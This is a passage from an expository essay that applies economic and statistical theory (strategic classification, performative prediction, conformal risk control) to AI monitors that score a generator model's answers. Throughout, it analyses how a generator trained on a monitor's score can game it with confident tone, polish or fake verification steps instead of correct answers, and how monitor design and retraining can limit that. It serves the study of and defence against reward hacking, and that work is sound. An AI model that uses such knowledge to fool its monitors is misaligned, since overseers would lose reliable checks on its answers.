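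### Giving less weight to what is easy to change

So far the generator has gained only by crossing a threshold, but developers often use the score itself as the reward. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a rule of this graded kind. Each agent has a natural level η, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability γ. The designer observes x and uses the estimate βx plus a constant. Agents respond to the weight β by raising x, so that

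x = η + mβγ,

where m is how manipulable the data are. More weight on x makes gaming more worthwhile and x less informative.

If m = 1 and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, then the mean squared error with the best constant is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term comes from using too little of the information in x, and the second comes from gaming.

| How the designer chooses the weight | β | Mean squared error |
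|---|---|---|
| Ignore x | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fit to data from before the rule existed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Choose in advance, allowing for the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weight that fitted the old data perfectly is now no better than ignoring x. The best weight is even lower than the one repeated refitting reaches. It's hard to keep using, because a regression on the data it produces gives a different weight, 0.74. In this example the best weight improves only slightly on refitting, but most of the improvement over the original weight comes from relying less on x.

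For a monitor, the advice means giving less weight to features that a generator can easily change, even if they still predict correctness. If the generator responds to the monitor partly by improving its answers, this also weakens its incentive to improve them. Frankel and Kartik assume that the response is all gaming, so their designer loses nothing by weakening the incentive.

Gaming does no damage if agents with higher natural levels always find it easier to raise x, as in Spence's model, because the designer can still work out the natural level η exactly. The designer loses information when gaming ability varies for reasons other than η. A generator's gaming ability probably varies with the question. A request for a historical explanation leaves much more room for persuasive detail than a request for a single number, so a high score may reflect the type of question more than the quality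 of the answer.

In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik find that when stakes rise, an agent's behaviour reveals more about its ability to game and less about how it would act without an incentive to do so. Showing the behaviour to more observers can also make it less informative to existing ones. A developer who uses one monitor for rewards, routing and public confidence scores may raise the stakes in the same way.

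### When a monitor encourages better answers

If nothing a model did could change a monitor's score, the model could not game the monitor, but training on that score would not improve the model either. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can reward the kind of effort the evaluator wants rather than effort that only looks good.

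Their example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both, cheat on the test, or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only one score counts, cheating or copying raises it more than studying does. But if both count equally, an hour of study adds 4 points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3, so the student studies.

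Matching one hour of study takes the student 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total, so studying is faster. If study added only 1 point to each score, cheating and copying would take just 2/3 of an hour in total, and no sensible weighting could make the student study. In general, if some rule that rewards higher scores can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

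A developer could use this by combining monitors that a generator has to fool in different ways. For example, one might recompute the numbers in an answer while another looks up the facts. A correct answer passes both, but a trick that fools the first shouldn't help with the second. This benefit disappears if both monitors also respond to confident wording. If a change of tone adds 3 points to both scores, and 40 minutes spent on it gains as much as an hour of study, reweighting the monitors can't fix the problem because both scores rise equally.

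*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines improvement under a classifier f as the average true label after people have responded to f, minus the average before. A positive difference means that f encourages improvement, and anything else counts as gaming. This is a lenient test for monitors, because a training run that raises accuracy by one point and the monitor's score by thirty still counts as improvement.

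Suppose an employer rewards contributions to open-source software. The reward makes people better programmers only if contributing improves their skills, but the same data can also be explained by good programmers tending to contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is as hard as discovering the causal relationships between the variables. A large collection of labelled old answers therefore isn't enough to decide which features a monitor can safely reward. A developer could find out more by training a generator to produce a feature, such as written-out calculations, and checking whether accuracy rises.

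Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause correctness can still lead to better answers. In another of their examples, the classifier uses only a feature that is a consequence of quality, yet people improve because raising quality and the feature together takes less effort than raising the feature alone. Tidiness in a worked solution may be like this. It doesn't make an answer right, but solving the problem may be the easiest way to produce a tidy solution. That may not remain true for a capable generator.

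The threshold also affects whether the model polishes a wrong answer or solves the problem properly. Suppose a wrong answer starts with a score of 0.5. Polishing it adds 0.1 and takes 0.2 units of effort, while solving the problem adds 0.3 and takes 0.6. With a threshold of 0.55, polishing is enough and takes less effort. With a threshold of 0.75, only solving the problem gets the answer accepted. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, analyse a version in which the increases are random, and find that a designer who anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold, which leads more unqualified people to improve. They assume that improvement tends to raise the score more than manipulation does. If polishing can raise it just as much, as it can with a monitor that scores mostly on tone, a stricter threshold does not have this effect.

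### What gaming costs a generator

Most of the elements have a natural counterpart in training.

| Element of the model | Counterpart for a generator |
|---|---|
| Published classifier | A monitor that stays fixed while the generator trains |
| Features of the input | The answer's content, reasoning, length and tone |
| Value of acceptance | The weight of the monitor's score in the reward |
| Cost of a change | The KL penalty, competing rewards, the difficulty of finding the change |
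| Best response | The generator that a long training run would produce |

The cost is the hardest part to apply to a generator. Hardt and colleagues had in mind expenses such as the price of books, but a generator spends no money, so the account below is an inference from how training works.

The KL penalty is the most explicit cost. If developers subtract λ times the KL divergence from the reward, the ideal trained generator gives each answer a probability proportional to

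P_old(y) · exp(score(y)/λ).

Suppose the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the original generator wrote accepted answers to a question once in a thousand attempts, the trained one writes them 96% of the time. If it wrote them once in a million attempts, the trained one writes them 2% of the time. So the penalty discourages answers that the original generator rarely wrote, whether they are right or wrong.

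A yes-or-no reward favours all accepted answers by the same factor, so the ideal result is selection rather than gaming. But if a graded score gives a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.7, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one by e², or about 7. A larger λ weakens both this effect and any improvement.

Competing rewards can make gaming less worthwhile for wrong answers in particular, which the KL penalty can't. Checking some answers against a key does this, whereas a length penalty doesn't because it applies to right answers too. In the earlier case where polishing a wrong answer reduced the reward by 2 per unit, no threshold worked. If developers check 10% of answers and subtract 8 for each accepted answer that turns out to be wrong, getting a wrong answer accepted is worth only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 on average. The generator then gains from polishing a wrong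 answer at 0.5 only up to 0.6, so thresholds from 0.6 to just under 0.8 work again. This assumes that the generator can't tell which answers the developers will check.

The last difficulty is finding the change at all. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the generator happens to write. If it produces a certain kind of convincing answer once in 10,000 attempts, training needs about 10,000 attempts before there is anything to reward. This difficulty probably depends on how hard the question is. On an easy question, the generator constantly produces the right answer, which is also the easiest way to get a high score. On a question it almost never gets right, a convincing wrong answer may be far easier to find. Spence's condition would then hold on easy questions but fail on hard ones, where the monitor is needed most.

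### How well the model fits a generator

Applicants each decide separately, whereas one generator writes all the answers. The formal model can handle this because Hardt and colleagues also have a single contestant respond for the whole population. But that contestant can change one input without affecting the rest. A generator uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns on one question carries over to others.

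Sharing habits across questions makes some kinds of gaming more worthwhile. A turn of phrase that gets wrong answers accepted might be too hard to find for the sake of one question, but it could be worth finding if it works on thousands. Sharing also limits gaming, because the generator may not be able to polish only its wrong answers. If a habit adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking stays the same and the designer can raise the threshold by 0.1. Habits do serious damage when they help wrong answers more than right ones, such as removing hedges that right answers rarely had.

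Training is also gradual, and it may stop well short of a best response. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that perfect best responses describe even people poorly. If borrowers responded perfectly to a cutoff, credit scores would cluster exactly at it, with a gap just below. American credit scores from 2003 had no such pattern around 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates. Scores on New York's high school exams did jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust them during grading, and the jump disappeared after reforms largely prevented this. Unlike most people, the teachers knew the cutoff exactly and controlled the score directly.

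Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model instead. Each agent responds perfectly, but to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. If the real parameters are θ, the agent perceives θ + ξ, where ξ is random with standard deviation σ, and chooses the x′ that maximises

γ · f_{θ+ξ}(x′) − c(x, x′),

where γ is now the value of acceptance. Some agents aim too low and fail, others do more than necessary, and some give up although the change would have paid.

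Noise changes which threshold is best. Suppose again that the cost is 5 per unit for all answers, and that half the answers are right and start at 0.6, while half are wrong and start at 0.5. Suppose also that the perceived threshold for each answer is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold of 0.75, which made no errors without noise, still accepts no wrong answers, but it accepts only 34% of the right ones, so 67% of its decisions are correct. A threshold of 0.6 accepts all the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, so 76% of its decisions are correct. In simulations by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the best threshold also fell as the noise grew.

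In the noisy-response model, agents make independent mistakes, which average out. A generator that has learned something slightly wrong about the monitor, however, may apply it to every answer, so two training runs could end with quite different results. The generator's mistakes should also shrink as training continues, so a developer who lowers the threshold because an early version responds clumsily would leave the monitor exposed to a later one. How serious that is depends partly on how often the developer updates the monitor.

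The contestant in the original model knows the classifier, but a generator usually has no description of its monitor. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for agents with incomplete knowledge of both the classifier and the causal relationships. Jagadeesan and colleagues discuss a field experiment in Kenya in which participants earned a reward if an app classified them as high earners. Participants tended to change their behaviour in the right direction when they could see the app's formula, though with a lot of variation, but often didn't when the formula was hidden.

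Reinforcement learning on the monitor's score largely removes the protection of keeping the monitor secret. The generator doesn't need a description of the monitor, because it receives a score for every answer it tries during training. Hardt and colleagues warned that outsiders can learn about a secret classifier from its decisions, and training provides a very large number of them. Secrecy should help more when developers train the generator on something other than the monitor's score.

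Even then, a capable model may be able to guess what a monitor rewards. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. The models didn't see the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores by about as much as the theoretical best response or more, and GPT-5 beat the theoretical response in two settings. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the theoretical agents used only a linear approximation of the rule. Loans and admissions are also familiar topics, and the models were advising others, not changing their own answers to raise a score. Still, the results are evidence that not knowing the rule hinders language models less than it hindered the participants in Kenya.

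Recent behavioural work has focused on human psychology. For example, *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds loss aversion, personal reference points and distorted judgements of probability to the model. There's no obvious reason to expect the same biases from a training algorithm, but the two errors the paper identifies also apply to monitors. Over-defence means guarding against gaming that doesn't happen. With a threshold of 0.75 and a generator that never adapts, the monitor rejects every right answer scored between 0.6 and 0.75. Under-defence means that agents go further than the designer expected. This is a particular risk when developers reward the score itself, because raising it past the threshold then earns more reward.

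## Retraining the monitor until it stops changing: performative stability

A developer who can't predict how a generator will respond to a monitor can keep retraining the monitor instead. The developer labels a sample of the new answers, refits the monitor to them and deploys it. The generator adapts again, and the developer repeats the process. In Frankel and Kartik's model of manipulable data, this kind of refitting moved the weight from 1 to 0.68, where it stayed, although a weight of 0.59 gave a lower error. So retraining can settle on a monitor that isn't the best one, and it can also fail to settle.

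*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if making it changes the data it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory describes how the data change but not why, so it can cover a generator without assuming anything about its costs or goals.

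### Stable and optimal monitors

Let θ be the monitor's parameters and z a question and answer, labelled right or wrong. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the monitor's error on z, for example as the squared difference between its score and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The distribution map D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of labelled questions and answers when that monitor is in use. If developers train the generator on the score, D(θ) describes the answers the generator writes after it has adapted to the monitor.

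| Term | Formula | Meaning for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Performative risk | PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of ℓ(z; θ) | The monitor's average error on the answers that its own use brings about |
| Repeated risk minimisation | θ_next minimises E over z from D(θ_now) of ℓ(z; θ) | The developer fits the next monitor to answers written in response to the current one |
| Performatively stable point | θ_PS minimises E over z from D(θ_PS) of ℓ(z; θ) | Retraining returns the same monitor |
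| Performative optimum | θ_PO minimises PR(θ) | No other monitor has a lower error once the generator has responded to it |

To check stability, a developer compares all monitors on the same answers, the ones that the current monitor brought about. To find the optimum, the developer has to judge each monitor on the answers that it would bring about itself. This takes much more compute, because the developer would have to train a generator against each candidate to see those answers.

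Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which the distribution map draws a labelled answer, replaces it with the generator's best response and keeps the old label. The general theory also allows labels to change, so it can describe a generator that improves. A designer who chooses a threshold in advance, as in the previous section, is looking for the performative optimum.

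### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the forecaster predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

1/2 + μX + εθX,

so the forecast pushes the coin in its own direction with strength ε. With squared error, the ordinary fit to data from before anyone made forecasts is μ, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table takes μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2.

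| Forecaster | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual frequency | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimum | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves θ from 0.20 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and on towards 0.25. The stable forecaster is calibrated, but the optimal one isn't, because exaggerated forecasts make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A developer who wants to show users accurate probabilities might therefore prefer the stable point.

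A monitor would be in a similar position if the generator got extra practice on the kinds of question where its answers scored high, which would make high scores partly self-fulfilling. Gaming has the opposite effect, since rewarding a feature makes answers with that feature less reliable. If ε is −0.2, the ordinary fit is still 0.20, but the stable point is 0.17 and the optimum is 0.14. The three values fall in the same order in Frankel and Kartik's model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as a new name for Goodhart's law. The coin with positive ε shows one reason, since its forecast strengthens the relationship it relies on.

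### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions, each with its own constant.

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two monitors are a distance d apart in their parameters, the answers they bring about differ by at most εd. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
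- **Smoothness, β.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the monitor's parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in a data point.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards by at least γ everywhere. It therefore has one lowest point and no flat stretches.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable monitor from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that stable monitor by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of what it was.

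To see why, suppose two monitors are a distance d apart and each is retrained on the answers the language model gives in response to it. The two sets of answers differ by at most εd. The gradient of the loss on the first set is zero at the monitor that fits that set best, so by smoothness the gradient on the second set is at most βεd there. By strong convexity, the gradient on the second set grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from its minimum, so the monitor that fits the second set best is at most βεd/γ away. If βε/γ is below 1, retraining therefore brings the two monitors closer together. When one of them is the stable monitor, retraining leaves it unchanged and moves the other closer to it.

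Without a limit on sensitivity, retraining may have no stable point to converge to. In one counterexample, the monitor gives a single score θ between 0 and 1. If θ is at least 1/2, all the answers are wrong, so the developer retrains the monitor to output 0. If θ is lower, all the answers are right, so the developer retrains it to output 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists, although there is an optimum at 1/2.

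A mild response doesn't guarantee that retraining settles, either. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so the best θ is always at one end of the range, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small ε is. With squared error, β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1. If the outcome is 1 + εθ and ε is exactly 1, each round adds 1 to θ, so retraining never settles.

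Retraining can converge even when the condition isn't met, because the condition covers the worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who changed three of ten features in response to a credit model. Taking one gradient step per round converged when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

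Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between any stable point and any optimum by

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. If the generator hardly responds, the two are close together. But the bound can be too loose to be useful, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed with a simple loss. Take the version with β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so it converges to exactly that point, and the risk rises with every round. The bound allows a distance of 1.5 between the stable point and an optimum, although nothing in the range is more than 1 away from zero.

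Another difficulty is that the finite-sample version of the theorem requires a number of labelled examples that grows exponentially with the number of features. Halving the tolerated error multiplies that number by 2 for each feature, or by about a million for 20 features. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real monitors learn from far fewer examples than it requires.

The answers sampled for retraining may also change differently from the answers users receive. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a worst case in which reactions to predictions make them come true in the sample but fail in the wider population. This could happen if developers repeatedly retrain a generator and its monitor on benchmark questions. The generator might learn the answers to those questions, so that its high scores there are accurate, but learn only to sound right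 on others.

### Stable but uninformative monitors

In the earlier tone example, 80% of assertive answers and 30% of hedged ones were right. After training on the monitor's score, the generator wrote only assertive answers, and the retrained monitor gave every answer a score of 0.6. Whether the retrained monitor is stable depends on what the generator does next.

Suppose the developer keeps training the same generator with a monitor that gives every answer 0.6. Hedging again would not raise the generator's scores, so its answers stay assertive. Since 60% of them are right, retraining the monitor on them produces the same monitor. That monitor is stable and perfectly calibrated, but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its stability also depends on how it scores hedged answers, which are no longer in its new training data.

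Suppose instead that the developer starts each training run from the original generator. Training against a monitor that ignores tone leaves the original hedges in place, so the next retrained monitor uses tone again. Training against that monitor removes the hedges, the monitor after it ignores tone, and the cycle repeats. Each monitor fits the previous set of answers but fits the next set poorly. When the monitor uses tone, the new answers are all assertive and all get 0.8, although 60% are right. The monitor that ignores tone makes no use of the informative hedges in the answers it scores.

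A KL penalty for leaving the original style can break this cycle by making the response partial. Assume that training changes only the wording of answers and starts from the original generator each time. By the earlier formula for a KL penalty of weight λ, it then multiplies the odds of assertive wording by

exp[(assertive score − hedged score)/λ].

Retraining then settles within a few rounds at the following stable points.

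| Penalty λ | Assertive answers | Score if assertive | Score if hedged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the score | 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

Every monitor in the table is calibrated, and accuracy is always 60%. With any penalty, some hedges remain, and they are even stronger evidence of a wrong answer than before, so the retrained monitor keeps using them and the generator keeps avoiding them. As the penalty weakens, the monitor gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With λ = 0.1, a sample of 500 labelled answers would include only about five hedged ones, too few to estimate their accuracy well.

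A developer who anticipates how the generator will respond can do better than the stable point. With λ = 0.1, the monitor with the lowest squared error scores assertive answers at about 0.63 and hedged ones at about 0.49. Because this difference is small, the generator keeps more of its hedges, leaving 18% of answers hedged. The AUC is 0.65, compared with 0.51 at the stable point, and the squared error is 0.222, compared with 0.238. But this monitor isn't calibrated, since 69% of the assertive answers and 19% of the hedged ones are right. Refitting it to correct these scores increases the generator's incentive to drop its hedges, and most of the advantage disappears.

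### Perfect calibration with nearly the highest error

A stable monitor can be much worse than the alternatives even if it passes demanding calibration tests. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which a single event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher.

No single forecast matches the frequency it leads to. A forecast of 0.50 leads to a frequency of 0.51, and a forecast of 0.51 leads to a frequency of 0.50, so retraining alternates between them. But a forecaster can choose at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it. Its forecasts then match the outcomes on average, and it passes every calibration test that varies continuously with the forecast, to any desired precision. Its squared error is about 0.25, which is nearly the highest possible, while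 forecasting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.01.

If the monitor forecasts whether an answer is correct, 99% of answers are correct under the best forecast of 1, but only 1% are correct under the equally good forecast of 0. Performative risk is the same in both cases because it measures only how well the monitor predicts. A developer who cares about the answers needs a loss that also rewards correct ones, which the framework allows.

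Perdomo's paper also shows that if forecasts affect only outcomes, an efficient algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts, however abruptly outcomes respond. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable set of calibration tests are also stable. The algorithm may need to randomise, as in the example.

Because the result covers only effects on outcomes, it doesn't apply to most gaming of a text-only monitor, which changes the answers the monitor takes as input. It comes closer to applying to a monitor that estimates accuracy from the question alone, because training doesn't change the questions. Even then, Perdomo assumes that the outcome for each question depends only on that question and its forecast. A generator uses the same weights for all questions, so scores on one topic can affect its accuracy on another.

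### What survives strong feedback

Training may change only which answers appear, or it may also change what their wording indicates about correctness. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the first kind of change covariate shift and the second concept shift. Writing correct answers more often can be pure covariate shift, while the tone example is concept shift because the relationship between assertive wording and correctness has changed.

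Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that covariate shift alone doesn't change the best monitor if the monitor can represent any function of the text and every kind of answer still appears sometimes. This is close to the earlier argument that no generator can fool an ideal monitor. For concept shift, Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an input x, when monitor h is in use, is

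αf\*(x) + βh(x).

Here f\* is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as whether a calculation in the answer is correct, and β is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with squared error and a penalty δ on the squared size of the scores gives

next monitor = [αf\* + β × current monitor]/(1 + δ).

Retraining converges whenever β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The limit is f\* multiplied by α/(1 + δ − β). If β is positive, the limit therefore ranks the answers in the same order as f\*, even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal. But convergence can be slow. For example, with α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds.

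Retraining doesn't preserve the monitor's scores. With α = 0.1, β = 3 and δ = 3, the monitor settles at a tenth of the stable signal. A developer can't correct this by multiplying the scores by ten, because using the rescaled monitor would change the outcomes.

Feedback that varies between inputs can change the ranking too. Suppose one kind of answer has a stable part αf\* of 0.6 and feedback of −0.5, because it is easy to game, and another has a stable part of 0.5 and no feedback. Without a penalty, retraining gives them scores of 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 and 0.5, which reverses their order. Varying feedback seems to describe a generator more realistically than uniform feedback, since some questions leave much more room for persuasive detail than others.

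Hardt also analyses language models that developers train on a mixture of real data and the models' own output. The same calculation applies if developers save money by letting the current monitor label some of its own training data. If an answer key supplies 20% of the labels and the monitor supplies 80%, each round of retraining removes a fifth of the remaining error, provided the link between text and correctness doesn't change. If the answer key supplies no labels, the monitor never changes, so retraining appears to have converged whatever mistakes the monitor makes.

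### Neural networks and sudden responses

Most monitors are neural networks, whose loss isn't strongly convex in the weights, as the condition requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring the distance between two monitors' predictions instead of their weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the weights. Comparing predictions also suits a generator, because the monitor's weights affect the generator's training only through the scores.

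In exchange, they need a stricter limit on how much the data change:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε · (average squared difference between the scores of f′ and f).

The χ² divergence becomes very large when something rare becomes common, and infinite when something previously absent appears. Retraining converges if √(Cε) · M/γ < 1, where M bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, γ is the strong convexity constant of the loss in the prediction, and C ≥ 1 bounds the factor by which any input can become rarer than in the original data. If the loss is half the squared error and scores lie between 0 and 1, M and γ are both 1, so the condition requires ε to be below 1.

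Training on a monitor's score can easily exceed this limit. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, training raised the frequency of accepted answers from one in a thousand to 96%. If this happened on every question, the χ² divergence would be about 920. The average squared difference between two sets of scores can't be more than 1, so ε would have to be at least 920. The theorem can't guarantee that retraining converges in this case, but it still might. The tone example with λ = 0.1 also violates the condition, yet it settles in a few rounds.

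The condition fits milder responses better. Mofakhami and colleagues give the example of users who change a few details of a post and resubmit it after a social media platform automatically rejects it. They model this by drawing new values for the rejected posts' easily changed features. In experiments of this kind, they trained neural networks to stable points. This setup resembles a system that requests another answer when the monitor rejects the first, but not a long training run that makes a previously rare style universal.

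Another problem is that a small change in the monitor can cause a large change in the answer's score. In the earlier threshold example, raising a score cost 5 per unit and acceptance was worth 1. A wrong answer that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.69 if the threshold is 0.69, but stays at 0.5 if the threshold is 0.71, so a change of 0.02 in the threshold moves the score by 0.19. With thresholds of 0.699 and 0.701, a change of 0.002 moves it by 0.199. No finite ε can bound this response, because the jump stays near 0.2 however close the two thresholds are to 0.7 on either side.

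In a large population of applicants, the jumps average out. People start at different scores, so a small change in the threshold affects only the few who are close to giving up, and the overall distribution changes gradually. A generator's answers may change less gradually, because if a habit such as adding a fake verification step becomes worthwhile at a certain reward, training could introduce it across thousands of questions at once.

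### Generators with a history

With a distribution map, we assume that the same monitor always leads to the same answers. That may be reasonable if each training run starts from the original generator and lasts long enough, but less so if developers continue from the latest version, because the result then depends on what earlier monitors rewarded. This is why "always 60%" was stable in one version of the tone example but not in the other.

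Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the convergence results to data with a history. In place of a distribution map, this setting uses a transition map,

new answers = Tr(previous answers, current monitor).

A slow response can help retraining converge. In the coin example with μ = 0.2 and ε = −1.2, the coin reacts strongly against the forecast. If it responds fully each round, retraining overshoots by more each time, and θ goes from 0.20 to −0.04 and then to 0.25. If the coin instead moves only halfway to its full response each round, θ goes from 0.20 to 0.08, then to 0.092, and settles near 0.091. But a slow response doesn't make retraining converge when the feedback is positive and too strong. With ε = 1.2, retraining still diverges under the halfway response, though more slowly.

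Gradual adaptation can also mislead a developer about whether the monitor is stable. After a short training run, the answers may have changed so little that retraining barely changes the monitor, even though the generator may still be adapting.

Some generators may never settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, let the data depend in any way on all the models used so far. They call a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. A developer could use this definition to evaluate a series of monitor updates even if the updates never stop. But the fixed alternative is still evaluated on answers written in response to other monitors, so this definition, like ordinary stability, doesn't account for how the generator would respond to that alternative. In the tone example,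 a long run of "always 60%" monitors meets the definition if the generator stays assertive.

### When the generator changes for other reasons

Developers also update generators for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as teaching them a new programming language. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model a mixture of both kinds of change. At time t, the data come from

(1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

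where P_t is a distribution that the monitor doesn't affect and α_t is its share of the data.

The outside share dilutes the response to the monitor, which makes retraining easier to stabilise. The convergence condition becomes ε < γ/[(1 − α)β], where α is the smallest outside share over time. If at least half of the data always come from outside, the sensitivity ε can be twice as high as without outside data. But if P_t changes, so does the stable point, and each retraining fits data from the previous step. Lee and Zrnic show that the extra loss, compared with using the current stable point at every step, is limited by the total distance the stable point moves.

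The experiment used credit data from 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who changed their features to get better scores. A larger outside share reduced the extra loss when the outside distribution stayed fixed, but increased it when that distribution moved randomly each round.

The mixture fits fairly well when a monitor serves several generators and developers train only some of them on its score. Answers from a generator that doesn't change would then help the retraining settle, while replacing generators often would disrupt it. The mixture fits less well when one generator undergoes both kinds of training, because both change the same weights. Learning a new subject could change how the generator responds to the monitor, whereas Lee and Zrnic keep D(θ) fixed. A monitor that was stable before such an update might then need retraining, even if the update had nothing to do with its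 scores.

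## How far a statistical guarantee carries over to new answers

Calibration describes how accurate a monitor's scores are on average, but a developer may want to promise users that, for example, "at most 10% of the answers we release are wrong". Conformal prediction and risk control are statistical methods that support such a promise with a sample of labelled answers. They work with any monitor, even a bad one, because they take the error rates from the labels and use the scores only to decide which answers to trust. But they assume future answers resemble the sample, and further training can make that false.

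### Turning scores into a guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single guess. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled answers that were not used to train the monitor. The monitor's error is 1 minus its score if the answer is right, and the score itself if the answer is wrong. If the 90th smallest of these errors is 0.7, the set for a new answer contains every label that would make the error 0.7 or less. An answer scored 0.9 gets the label "right", one scored 0.2 gets "wrong", and one scored 0.5 gets both.

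If the new answer comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time. This percentage is called the coverage. The argument requires only that the 100 answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Coverage is still at least 90% with a bad monitor, but more of the sets contain both labels.

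Coverage limits the share of misses among all answers, but by itself it doesn't limit their share among released answers. If misses are 10% of all answers and the system releases only the 20% labelled "right", all the misses could be among those released. Half of the released answers could then be wrong.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, control the error rate among released answers directly. The developer lists some candidate thresholds in advance. For each threshold, the developer counts how many labelled answers pass and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most 10%. If there are K thresholds and the developer tolerates a probability δ that the guarantee fails, each bound may fail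 with probability at most δ/K.

With ten thresholds, δ = 5% and 500 accepted answers, Hoeffding's bound adds 7.3 percentage points to the observed error rate. A 10% error limit therefore allows at most 2.7% of the accepted answers in the sample to be wrong. The exact binomial bound allows about 6.5%. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm doesn't divide δ by the number of thresholds, and it tries every observed score as a threshold, so their proof doesn't cover it as written. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) offers a less cautious method, but its guarantee is asymptotic and may not hold for a small sample.

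All of these methods assume a fixed generator. Dong and Shinnou state this assumption explicitly, and theirs also covers the randomness with which the generator picks its words. The rest of the system has to stay the same too. In the earlier example where the system kept asking until the monitor accepted an answer, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 20% to 36%, although neither model had changed.

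### What a change in the answers can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It's 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. "The set contains the true label" is an event, so its probability can't change by more than this distance. If coverage was at least 1 − α on the old answers, then on the new ones

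coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(old, new).

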